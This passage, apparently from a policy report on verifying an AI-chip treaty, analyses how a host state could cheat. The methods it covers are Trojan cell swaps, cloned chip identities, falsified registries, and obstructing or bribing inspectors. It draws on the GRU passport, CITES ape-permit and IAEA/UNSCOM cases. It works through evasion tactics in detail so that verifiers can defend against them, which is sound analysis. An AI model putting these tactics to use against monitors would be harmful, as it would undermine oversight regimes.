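Puschner's team thought that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would improve the results. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 study, went back to its images to see whether the microscopes were the problem. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images, and combined 50 examples of each type to remove noise. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical patterns.

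The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of cells had identical patterns at 28 nanometres, as did one pair each at 90 and 40. At 65 nanometres, the closest pairs scored 0.97. In most of the lookalike pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other inverts it. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish cells with identical patterns, but images that show doping might. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer processes to be worse, but they are extrapolating from a single 28-nanometre library.

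To see what an attacker could do with lookalike cells, researchers swapped three cells in a 65-nanometre design of a small open-source processor and two in a 28-nanometre version. The swaps disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected parts of the system. The researchers did not manufacture the altered designs, and the Trojan is crude, because anyone who tested the protection would notice it. A Trojan that waited for a rare trigger would need far more swaps.

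The paper's new comparison method found every swapped cell from the 2023 experiment, including the three that the original method had missed, although it raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nanometres. Designers can also avoid the lookalikes with little loss. Dorschel and colleagues redid the 28-nanometre design without the nine cell types involved, and the penalties were 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. A swap becomes visible once the design contains no cell with a lookalike, and a treaty could require every covered chip to be designed this way.

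Both studies assume that the design file is honest. In the host state, the government can tell the designer to put the Trojan in the design, and the finished chip will match its file. A verifier would therefore have to review the design as well as the chip, and few states would want to show a rival the complete plans of their best AI chip. Dorschel and colleagues also limit their attacker to swapping cells from the fab's standard library, because they believe that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an unrestricted attacker.

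### Does random variation bind the maker?

Physical unclonable functions seem to get around the factory's control over identifiers. They identify each chip by accidental physical differences, so even the manufacturer should be unable to give two chips the same identity.

A verifier would enrol a chip by sending it a set of inputs, called challenges, and recording its responses. Later the verifier would repeat a challenge and compare the new response with the old one. Two readings of the same chip differ slightly, so the comparison has to tolerate a few mismatched bits. Alternatively, the chip can use a fuzzy extractor, an error-correcting method that turns noisy readings into the same secret each time.

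*Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (Abecasis, Mateus and Vlachou, 2025) states the security claim exactly, using a definition from earlier work. The device is unpredictable if, after an attacker has tried any feasible number of challenges, its response to a new one still contains at least m bits of uncertainty for that attacker. The new challenge must differ from every earlier one by at least some minimum number of bits.

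This definition describes genuine devices, and early protocols assumed that every device was genuine. Cryptographers have since studied dishonest makers. In their models, a malicious device is anything that accepts challenges and returns responses in the right format. It may run an ordinary program, and in some models it can store the challenges it has received. In one version, a program is wrapped around a genuine device, and an honest user cannot tell the result from a genuine device alone. Abecasis and colleagues also model devices that communicate with their maker after delivery.

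In these models, manufacturing variation does not stop a maker from giving two chips the same identity, because the maker can put the same program into both and they will give the same responses. If the verifier expects some noise, the program can add it. The maker still cannot copy a genuine device, but the verifier cannot tell from the responses whether it has one. Even with a genuine device, a fab that reads the responses during testing can later derive the same secret key.

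Several papers show that two parties who distrust each other can build protocols such as commitments, which let one party fix a value now and reveal it later, even if one of the parties supplies malicious devices. Abecasis and colleagues found an attack on a 2013 construction that later work had reused. Their repair works only if the malicious devices keep no memory and can receive messages from their maker but not send any. Proofs that these protocols are secure are not evidence that a chip's identity is unique.

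Unclonable functions would still be of some use to a verifier that enrolled the chips itself as they left the factory. The host state would have to build its fakes in advance, and each fake would be an altered circuit. An inspector could look for the alteration by imaging the small area of the die that holds the function, which is much easier than searching the whole chip for two swapped cells. The identity would then be about as trustworthy as that inspection and the sample of chips inspected.

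### Defences at the factory

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of remedies, covering threats from design through to manufacturing. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes overlapping safeguards, or defence in depth, with the strictest applied to the chips and workflows where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would carry out the verification, and privacy-preserving data sharing would help to overcome the industry's secrecy.

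AI chips under a treaty would presumably belong in the top tier. A neutral authority would be most useful against under-reporting and copied keys, which only someone in the factory can observe. It would be much less useful if it relied on the fab's data. Cryptography can prove that a declared output follows from the recorded yield without revealing the yield, but it cannot show that the fab recorded the yield truthfully. Harack and colleagues would ideally check hardware at every high-leverage point in the supply chain and require an unbroken chain of custody between those points. A physical count at the factory gate would verify total output better than any analysis of the chips.

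Industry proposals tend to rely on the fab's own records. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from SEMI, the trade association for chip makers and their suppliers, reports a speaker's case for using digital signatures to link design files, manufacturing data and the finished silicon. According to the article, this prevents Trojans and counterfeit replacements. The signatures would stop an outsider from slipping a false part into the supply chain, but if the fab itself signs a false record, the signature will still verify and make the record look more credible.

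The United States has begun to sort custom chips into levels of assurance for its own purposes. According to the chip company Rambus, the National Security Agency (NSA) released two reports on 25 August 2026, a catalogue of threats and a set of practices for the first of three planned levels. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue has 18 categories of compromise, including design software and circuit blocks from third parties. The guidance is for people who commission chips and can set terms for their suppliers. A verifier has no contract with the host state's fab, although a treaty could impose similar terms.

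An older idea removes the need to trust the chip to compute correctly. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes that an untrusted chip produce a proof that it has computed correctly, and that a trusted processor, which can be much slower, check the proof. If a Trojan changes a result, the check fails. This would suit a verifier who needs to rely on a calculation done on the host state's hardware. It would not catch a Trojan that leaks secrets while computing correctly, and it would not show how many chips exist.

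*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain infrastructure research group Flashbots, is more optimistic. It describes a verifiable supply chain as "within reach" because research on many of the pieces already exists, though it acknowledges that researchers have studied attackers inside the supply chain less than attackers who come later. The paper aims to protect hardware users from dishonest suppliers, but under a treaty the user and the supplier may be cheating together.

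### Which states could do this today?

A government can use coercion only at the production steps within its reach. An AI chip needs a design, a logic die from an advanced fab, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the die to the memory. The table shows the situation around 2025.

| Step | What control of it allows | Where the leading firms work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Trojans in the plans, and a weak scheme for keys | Mainly the United States (Nvidia, AMD), with Huawei in China |
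| Logic fabrication | False yields, repeated identifiers, altered circuits | Mainly Taiwan (TSMC), with smaller shares in South Korea, the United States and China |
| Memory | A limit on how many working chips anyone can finish | Mainly South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), with Micron of the United States |
| Packaging | A false count of finished chips | Mainly Taiwan |

For most AI chips, no single government controls all four steps. The American government could press Nvidia to change a design, but the fab that writes most of Nvidia's identifiers is in Taiwan. TSMC also has fabs in Arizona, which are subject to American law. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there. The dies then still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the American government would have needed help abroad to build a secret surplus of these chips. Taiwan's government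 has the most direct power over leading-edge production, but Taiwan is outside the United Nations and most states do not recognise it, so a treaty would need a special arrangement to cover its fabs.

China comes closest to controlling the whole chain for its own chips. Huawei designs them, and Chinese firms can package them. The Chinese foundry SMIC can fabricate them, though on older processes than TSMC's best. Memory was the weak point in 2025, when Chinese manufacturers were still developing high-bandwidth memory and Huawei relied partly on foreign stock. Every surplus AI chip needs its own memory, so a verifier that knew how many memory stacks a state had made or bought could estimate the maximum number of chips it could have produced in secret. That estimate will become less useful as Chinese memory production grows.

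Outsiders have only a rough idea of China's AI chip output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Some analysts thought the number was considerably higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of dies TSMC had made earlier. A surplus of 10,000 chips would be 5% of Kessler's figure, too small to detect when the estimates differ this much.

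## What can a state do through a registry it controls?

A state can also cheat after its chips have left the factory by falsifying the database that lists them. It needs a few database staff but no fab, so even a state that imports all its chips could do this.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry for the United States and its allies that would follow each cutting-edge chip from fabrication to destruction. He thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) and that random audits would probably catch diverted chips. The companies' reports could also be checked against one another, because one company's sale is often another's purchase.

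That check disappears if the host state keeps the registry for its own territory. This is quite likely, since nuclear safeguards already work that way. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which audits the accounts.

### Six kinds of false entry

Suppose the host state's registry has one row for each of its 100,000 declared chips, giving the chip's identifier, location and status. The state wants 10,000 chips that the verifier does not know about. In the table, Sites A and B are declared data centres and Site X is a secret one.

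| False entry | Chip | What the registry lists | What is true | What a reader of the registry alone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 00017 | Nothing | The chip is at Site X | Nothing, unless the numbering has unexplained gaps |
| Double registration | 00028 | Two rows, one at Site A and one at Site B | Two chips share the identifier | The repeat, if the reader has the whole list |
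| Deletion | 00039 | A row in March, none in June | The chip moved from Site A to Site X | A smaller total, or the missing row if the reader kept the March list |
| Back-dating | 00074 | Moved from Site A to Site B on 2 May | Staff wrote the entry on 9 May, and the chip is at Site X | Nothing, unless the reader copied the list between those dates |
| False destruction | 00085 | Destroyed on 14 June | The chip is at Site X | An unusually high failure rate |
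| Different versions | 00096 | Site A for one reader, Site B for another | Two chips share the identifier | Nothing, until the readers compare their lists |

Omission is the simplest of these methods because every entry in the registry can be true. If the fab had numbered all 110,000 chips in order, the gaps might reveal the omission, because one number in eleven would be missing. A careful fab would number the unregistered chips in a separate series. Omission is harder for a state that imports its chips, since the foreign seller has its own list of what it shipped.

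Double registration is easier to detect by comparison. The registry grows to 110,000 rows, and anyone with the whole file can find all 10,000 repeats by sorting it. The method makes sense only if outsiders can look up just one identifier at a time and never see both rows.

A state can achieve the same thing more safely by showing different versions of the registry to different readers. Comparing each chip's location with the registry would normally expose duplicates quickly. But if the inspector at Site A sees a list that places chip 00096 at Site A, and a colleague at Site B sees one that places it at Site B, both chips pass that check. To find the duplicate, the two inspectors would have to compare their lists, or pool their readings and look for repeated numbers, which takes far longer. The state has to know who will visit which site, because an inspector with the wrong version would find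 chips that are not on it.

A state that deletes rows from its registry risks being caught if anybody has an older copy. If it removes 10,000 of the 100,000 rows, someone who had earlier recorded 22 rows at random would have a 90% chance of holding at least one of the deleted rows. A reader who sees only the current list finds a consistent registry of 90,000 chips.

A state can back-date a registry entry when an inspector asks to see a chip that is missing. If an inspector asks on 9 May to see chip 00074 at Site A, the owner can enter a transfer to Site B dated a week earlier, which gives the state time to bring the chip back. Baker's minimum holding period does not prevent this, because the owner can also back-date the chip's arrival at Site A so that the period appears to have ended before the transfer.

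A state can hide false reports of destroyed chips most easily when its declared stock is large. In the first year, 10,000 destroyed chips would be 10% of the total, a high rate for such expensive equipment. After five years, when the state has declared 500,000 chips, the same number would add only two percentage points to the annual failure rate. Comparing that rate with other states' might not expose the false reports, because an old or badly cooled data centre could also explain the difference. Inspectors could prevent this by watching each destruction and first sending the chip a challenge to confirm its identity, provided that nobody had copied its device key.

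### Why ordinary database security does not help

Companies protect databases with access controls, audit logs and backups. In a post about TSMC's records, nacicankaya argues that these measures fail against a determined insider who has database access and a state's support. They also fail if the registry's owner is the one cheating, because the owner doesn't need to break in.

Access controls limit who may change an entry, but the owner grants the permissions. An audit log lists each change with a name and a time, but the owner stores the log and can edit it, or have authorised staff record a false change as a routine correction. Backups let the owner restore an earlier version, but the owner does not have to show one to a verifier. If the owner never registers a chip, it does not have to tamper with any of these safeguards, because there is no change to log and the chip is missing from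 the backups as well as the current list.

An auditor who works at the owner's terminals has a similar problem, because the owner's software produces everything on the screen. The auditor needs evidence from outside the owner's system, such as an earlier copy of the list or a cryptographic commitment (a short published fingerprint of the list, which exposes later changes).

A commitment does not help if the list was already false when the owner committed to it. nacicankaya considers this worry "somewhat contrived" in TSMC's case, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments much wanted them, and to pressure TSMC without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. That argument is reasonable for chips TSMC has already made, but it is much less reassuring about a host state that controls its fab and joins a treaty intending to cheat, because its easiest plan is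 to leave chips off the list from the start.

### Russia's passports for people who did not exist

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former officer of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury after exposure to a nerve agent. British authorities named two Russian travellers, "Alexander Petrov" and "Ruslan Boshirov", as the prime suspects. Russia's president said they were civilians, and the men told the broadcaster RT they had gone to Salisbury as tourists.

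The Russian state held the records that could settle the matter. According to Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect's Passport Data Shows Link to Security Services* (2018), a joint investigation with the Russian outlet The Insider, both names were in the central passport database, so a simple lookup would have confirmed that they existed. But Petrov's file was odd. It had no history before November 2009, when he received an internal passport, the identity document Russians must hold from age 14. A handwritten note mentioned a passport from 1999, but the database had no passport with that number. A stamp read "Do not provide any information", and the passport he had used to fly to London was missing from the file.

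Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from open and leaked data, compared the file with those of three other Russians who had the same name and date of birth. Those three files contained the usual old passports and addresses. A police source who regularly used the database had never seen the stamp before.

The numbers on the travel passports provided separate evidence. Petrov's and Boshirov's differed by only three. Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* (2018) compared them with the number on the passport of "Eduard Shirokov", the cover name of Eduard Shishmakov, a former Russian military attaché whom Poland had expelled for espionage. Shishmakov's passport, issued in August 2016, had the number 654341323, and Petrov's had 654341297. Petrov was already travelling on his in April, so the office had apparently issued only 26 passports in about four months,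 far fewer than an office serving the general public would issue. The Irish Times' *Russian passport leak may cast light on spy methods* adds that the St Petersburg news site Fontanka found other men with similar passport numbers who had listed the GRU's headquarters as their address.

The state had made the documents in an ordinary numbered series, and outsiders could tell from the numbers how small and unusual the group was. A host state could make the same mistake if it gave its surplus chips their own number range and an inspector later found a few of them.

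A third man had flown to London the same day under the name "Sergey Fedotov". According to Bellingcat's *Third Suspect in Skripal Poisoning Identified as Denis Sergeev, High-Ranking GRU Officer* (2019), he received a passport in that name in 2010 from the same Moscow desk that had issued the other men's cover passports. It supposedly replaced an earlier passport, which had never existed. His registered address belonged to an unrelated family called Fedotov, and his birthplace was changed from Kazakhstan to a Russian village. But his real date of birth and his patronymic, a middle name taken from the father's name, were left unchanged. Bellingcat searched a leaked 2012 database of Moscow residents for that combination and found 15 people. One of them, Denis Sergeev, had lived in the dormitory of the GRU's academy.

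Russian officials then seem to have deleted the entries. Bellingcat's *The Search for Denis Sergeev* (2019) reports that the group obtained Fedotov's passport details from a police travel database in October 2018. In December, two sources with access to the central passport database found no record of him. The tax authority's website no longer recognised Sergeev's passport, and the traffic police's website no longer recognised his car. By February 2019, Fedotov's travel records had also gone.

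The deletions came too late, because Bellingcat had hundreds of leaked databases from the previous twenty years, as well as airline bookings and border records. It found that only the border-crossing data were unaffected by the deletions. A source abroad supplied a scan of the passport photograph that was no longer available in Russia. The deletions also provided a new lead. GRU officers with no known link to Salisbury still appeared on the tax website, so Bellingcat looked for officers who had disappeared from it. It found one who had visited Bulgaria two weeks before Sergeev made a trip that coincided with the poisoning of an arms dealer there. Investigators later exposed changes to the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory in a similar way, using an earlier leaked copy.

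Much of this depends on anonymous sources and leaked files, which outsiders cannot easily check, but the conclusion about the aliases has better support. A British public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, whom the same nerve agent killed in July 2018, re-examined the evidence. Its chairman heard 40 witnesses in public and others in closed sessions (Hughes, 2025, *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*). According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2025), the report found that Petrov, Boshirov and Fedotov were all aliases of GRU agents. The inquiry relied on police work as well as published research, so it was at least partly independent of Bellingcat.

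### Guinea's permits for captive-bred apes

The second case concerns export permits under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which each member state issues through its own management authority. A chimpanzee caught in the wild cannot legally enter commercial trade, but one bred in captivity can, with the right papers, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. The permit marks a captive-bred animal with the letter C.

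Guinea's management authority issued permits with that letter for chimpanzees and gorillas that went to China. NGO investigators counted two chimpanzees in 2007, eight in 2008, 29 in 2009 and 61 in 2010, according to a news report in Pick-upau's *Environmental Panorama*. According to the same report, the CITES Secretariat, the convention's administrative office, knew of no captive-breeding operation for chimpanzees in Guinea.

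The importer's records showed the scale of the trade. *The CITES Secretariat and the epitome of double standards* (2016), by the investigator Karl Ammann, points to CITES trade data in which China declared imports of 61 chimpanzees and ten gorillas from Guinea in 2010. The numbers alone made captive breeding implausible. Wild chimpanzees give birth about once every five years. Even if captive ones bred twice as fast, a farm would need about 150 females to export 61 young a year, and nobody could have overlooked a farm of that size.

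But China's records repeated the false letter. Dialogue Earth cites Chinese import permit No 002645, for eight chimpanzees that went from Guinea to a Shanghai wildlife park in 2011, all in category C. The named exporter was "Birds Breeding Farm", a company registered in Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Chinese buyers got the animals they wanted and had no reason to query the paperwork. The second state's records therefore showed how many animals were traded and who the named exporter was, but not where the animals came from.

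According to an opinion piece published by the charity Save the Elephants, the CITES Secretariat would have stopped the fraud before the first export if states had still been required to send their permits to Geneva for scrutiny, a requirement that ended in 2000. That is probably too optimistic. By CITES's own account, the Secretariat noticed the exports in late 2010, raised them with Guinea and China in early 2011, found Guinea's answers unsatisfactory and asked to send a mission. Commercial sanctions followed only in May 2013, and Guinea was still issuing captive-bred documents then.

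A CITES committee paper records that Guinea later reported prosecuting and convicting key people involved in the fraudulent permits. This suggests corrupt officials more than a government policy, because a government that had ordered the fraud would hardly have prosecuted the people who carried it out. That is an important difference from the Russian case, but the permits would have looked the same to a customs officer in Shanghai either way.

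A later dispute with Guinea resembles back-dating. CITES allows exports of goods that the owner acquired before the convention covered the species, if the exporting state certifies this. Guinea had an inventory of 12,882 cubic metres of such timber, but its authority issued certificates for more. CITES reports that when the Secretariat visited in October 2023, Guinea's national commission claimed the original inventory had been wrong and the true volume was 14,000 cubic metres. The increase is about 9%, close to the host state's 10% surplus.

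The host state could make the same claim under a chip treaty that exempted existing chips. If the treaty covered only chips made from January onwards, the state could date its 10,000 extra chips to the year before. Dating them all to December would more than double that month's normal output of about 8,300, which a reader might notice. Spreading them across the year would add only 10% to each month, and the state could call the increase a late correction.

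### Genuine documents with false contents

Russia's government issued the passports and Guinea's management authority issued the permits, so neither case involved forgery, and an expert on paper, stamps or signatures would have found nothing wrong. A Chinese official who phoned Guinea to confirm a permit would have reached the office that had signed it.

Digital signatures would not have changed this, just as they do not correct a fab's false records. A valid signature on a false registry entry is useful mainly as evidence afterwards, because the registry's owner cannot easily blame a hacker for the entry.

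The contradicting evidence came from places the issuing state did not control, or from copies made before it changed the records. It existed largely because the GRU officers and the apes had crossed borders, and airlines, hotels and importers had made their own records. A surplus chip that never leaves the country would not create such records abroad.

The two cases may also make such frauds look easier to catch than they are, because both were discovered and nobody can count the false passports and permits that never attracted attention. Even these two took years to expose or stop. Sergeev had used the Fedotov identity for about nine years before Bellingcat named him, and about six years passed between the first suspicious chimpanzee exports and the sanctions. At 10,000 chips a year, the host state would have accumulated about 60,000 chips in six years and 90,000 in nine.

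## How can a state influence inspectors and their instruments?

Under a chip treaty, much of the evidence that the host state does not control would have to come from the verifier's own inspectors and the instruments they carry. The host state can try to influence both, but they need different defences, because an inspector can refuse and report a bribe, while an altered instrument gives false readings until somebody examines it.

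### Refusing named inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designates inspectors for each country it monitors, and the country may reject a candidate or later withdraw its consent. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but called the step disproportionate and unprecedented. He said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country.

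Iran defended the withdrawals in a note that the IAEA circulated to its members, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The note calls refusal a sovereign right and describes the withdrawals as a response to the political conduct of three European states on the agency's board. It argues that Iran could not reasonably place full confidence in inspectors from those states, and that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's Iran office at the end of 2024.

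A state can remove much of a verifier's expertise by refusing only a few inspectors, because that expertise is concentrated in a small group. Suppose the chip treaty's verifier has 120 inspectors, and 12 of them can recognise a repackaged chip or judge a fab's output from its machines. If the host state refuses four of those 12, it removes about 3% of the staff but a third of the experts.

The IAEA's standard agreement lets its board take up a state's repeated refusals to accept inspectors if they impede inspections, which leaves the outcome to diplomacy. A chip treaty could instead set a limit, say two refusals a year, and require the state to accept replacements with the same qualifications. Iran says it is ready to accept new inspectors, but newcomers do not know the plants. The limit would also need to cover visas. States complained in a 2023 *Joint Statement* to the agency's board that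 Iran had also denied visas to agency officials. The host state would probably resist any limit, since it may have good reason to suspect a particular inspector of spying.

### Delay and denied access

In July 1992, Iraq kept United Nations weapons inspectors out of its agriculture ministry in Baghdad for about three weeks. The team that then entered found nothing relevant, either because Iraq had moved the documents or because none had been there.

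A much shorter delay could be enough to hide chips. At eight chips to a server, the host state's 10,000 extra chips fill 1,250 servers. Fifty pairs of workers, each pair taking half an hour per server, would remove them all in about thirteen hours. Escorts can gain some of that time by choosing a slow route or phoning ahead. Baker therefore wants inspections at short notice and someone watching the exits.

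Delaying inspectors also does more damage when they are looking for chips than for uranium, because uranium leaves microscopic particles behind. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites it visited in 2019 and 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Calls on Iran to Urgently Cooperate* (2025). IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the board that Iran had tried to sanitise the sites. Iran denies that and blames the particles on sabotage. Chips leave no such trace in an emptied server room. Its cooling pipes and heavy power supply would look suspicious, but they could have served any computers.

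A state can also shut inspectors out altogether. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution on Iran. Early in 2026, Newsday reported that Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped work a second time.

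The agency's position in November 2026 is worse than it was before that second attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran has not opened the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

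Iran has given several reasons for refusing the IAEA access. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. In La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), a deputy foreign minister rules out access until the war has permanently ended, and suspects that the agency wants to inspect the damage to assess how well American weapons worked.

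Iran is at war, so its case is weak evidence of what a state would do in peacetime, but it is better evidence of how much a verifier can learn from outside. The agency saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not see what the vehicles carried. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no rebuilding at the damaged facilities.

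Satellites would be less useful for monitoring a working chip factory, because lorries come and go every day. Enriched uranium stocks also grow only while enrichment plants run, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three that Iran was known to be operating. The host state's fabs, by contrast, would keep running, and at the declared rate they would make about 140,000 chips in 17 months without inspectors. The verifier would have to rely on the state's account of all of them.

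### Bribes, threats and stolen documents

Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 1997, said in 2005 that Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered him about $2 million for favourable reports. Ekéus said he refused. Most known cases are probably refusals, since people who accept a bribe have little reason to talk about it. A state can easily afford such a bribe. If an AI chip costs $30,000, the 10,000 extra chips are worth $300 million, more than 100 times what Ekéus said he was offered.

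Threats can be hard to distinguish from ordinary security measures. In 2019, Iran briefly prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country and cancelled her accreditation. Iran said something she carried had set off an alarm at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant, but the IAEA disputed this account. Whichever account was right, other inspectors learned that Iran might detain them.

A recruited inspector can defeat random checks without falsifying a report, by telling the host state which building the team will visit next or which identifiers it will ask for. The host state can then have the right chips in place.

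A host state can also steal inspectors' confidential documents. In May 2025, the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence of highly confidential documents belonging to the Agency" in Iran's possession, which Iran had actively collected and analysed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters that this dated back a few years. When asked, he said the documents were not Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Iran called the charge slanderous and unproven.

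It is unclear from the public statements how Iran got the documents or whether they included inspection plans. Israel's prime minister claimed in 2022 that Iran had used stolen agency documents to evade the agency's investigations, but Israel is Iran's enemy and the agency has not publicly confirmed that Iran used them this way. The case is therefore good evidence that a state under inspection can obtain a verifier's secrets, but weaker evidence that Iran used them to prepare for visits.

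### Inspectors who serve another state

A host state's suspicions of inspectors are sometimes justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were specialists on loan from governments, which kept paying their salaries. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying, and in November 1997 it ordered the Americans among them to leave.

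In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams over three years. The commission had cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman, whose sources were unnamed officials and classified documents, the Americans hid antennas in the relay equipment that could pick up Iraqi military communications, and did not tell the commission. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with its chairman's approval, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons from it, so even an honest inspectorate may want to do things that look like spying.

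UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. The spying was only one of several reasons. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before reports of the spying appeared, but the reports gave it a good argument. The UN body that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none back.

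A chip treaty would have the same problem, because an inspector in a fab can learn yields and process details that a rival company would pay a great deal for. If a host state refuses inspectors, the verifier can't easily tell whether it is hiding a surplus or protecting trade secrets. Limiting what inspectors can learn beyond the number and identity of the chips would weaken the trade-secrets excuse.

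### Do mixed, rotating and random teams help?

Suppose the verifier has 60 inspectors available for the host state, and the state has secretly recruited six of them. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen team includes at least one recruit, and the chance that it consists only of recruits. The last two columns show the same chances after the host state has used its right of refusal to remove 20 honest inspectors.

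| Team size | At least one recruit | All recruits | At least one, after refusals | All, after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.06% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 48% | 1 in 50 million | 65% | 1 in 4 million |

If each member can report separately, a larger team makes it very unlikely that recruits could agree on a false report, but it also makes leaks more likely. A verifier could limit the damage by giving the team less to leak. If it chose the site by lot an hour before the visit, a recruit would have little time to warn anyone, and the host state would have no written plan to steal.

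A state will find it harder to influence citizens of its rivals, so mixing nationalities should make it easier to outnumber the inspectors it recruits. But this works only if the host state cannot choose the mix, and Iran withdrew its approval of some inspectors partly because of their nationality. Inspectors may also help their own governments. China's intelligence law would oblige a Chinese inspector to help its agencies, and UNSCOM's American inspectors show that a government may get such help without a law. A mixed team might therefore include both an inspector who leaks to the host state and one who spies on it.

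Rotating inspectors gives the host state less time to befriend or threaten each one, but it reduces expertise. If inspectors serve for three years and need one year to learn a country's facilities, a third of them are still learning at any time. Iran removed about the same share of the agency's core group. Rotating inspectors between sites within the country may be better, because it breaks up local friendships and keeps most of the knowledge.

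Duplicate analysis protects the next step, when samples leave the country. The IAEA sends swipe samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that the analysts do not know where they came from. If the host state had a 5% chance of influencing any one laboratory, independently of the others, it would influence all three laboratories in a set only once in 8,000 cases. The laboratories have to be in different countries because a government can pressure all of those in its own, as the treatment of Russian doping control staff shows.

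Two laboratories cannot check each other's findings on the same chip, because the examination involves grinding it down. They would have to examine different chips from the same batch, and both might be right even if their findings differed. The verifier could also include a few chips that it had altered itself, to see whether a laboratory reported them. A rival of the host state might also influence a laboratory to report an alteration that did not exist. One adverse result should therefore lead to an examination at another laboratory before anyone makes an accusation.

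### Whose instrument?

The verifier needs to know that an instrument's readings are true, which arms-control engineers call authentication. The host state needs to know that the instrument reveals nothing beyond what the treaty allows, which they call certification. Either side can meet its own need by building the instrument at home.

Either side could misuse the ECID reader. On many chips, it plugs into a test port that also gives engineers some access to the internal circuits, so a reader built by the verifier might copy firmware or leave something behind in the chip. One built by the host state might display whatever number the registry contains. A host state might refuse foreign equipment because of cases like UNSCOM's relay stations, and the verifier would refuse local equipment because of the falsified registry entries.

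Engineers from both sides can design the instrument together, using parts and software that each has reviewed. British and Norwegian specialists did this in a research project on warhead inspections that began in 2007. Their detector measured the gamma rays from a container but showed only whether the contents passed the test, because the full spectrum could reveal how a weapon was built. Joint design does not prove that the instrument used in an inspection matches the agreed design, and a hidden change to one of its chips could be as hard to find as a hardware Trojan in the AI chips themselves.

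Random selection deals with part of that problem. Suppose the host state supplies 20 identical readers. The verifier chooses 10 at random to take home and dismantle, and uses one of the remaining 10. If the host state has rigged one reader, that reader has a 50% chance of escaping dismantling and then a 10% chance of being the one used, so the fraud succeeds 5% of the time. If the state has rigged two, the chance that both escape is 24%, and the overall chance of success falls to 4.7%.

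The odds are worse for the verifier if it puts all 10 remaining readers into service, because a single rigged unit then gets through half the time. In that case, the verifier should assign the readers to sites by lot, so that the host state cannot choose where the rigged one goes. The verifier must also choose the units it will take away to dismantle before any of them has measured something secret, because the host state will not let them leave after that. Both sides then have to seal the readers that stay. If the verifier or a third country made the readers, the host state can dismantle its own share in the same way.

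All of this works only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged unit. If it cannot, dismantling ten units is no better than dismantling one. The easiest way to make alterations visible is to use much simpler chips.

### Processors from the 1970s

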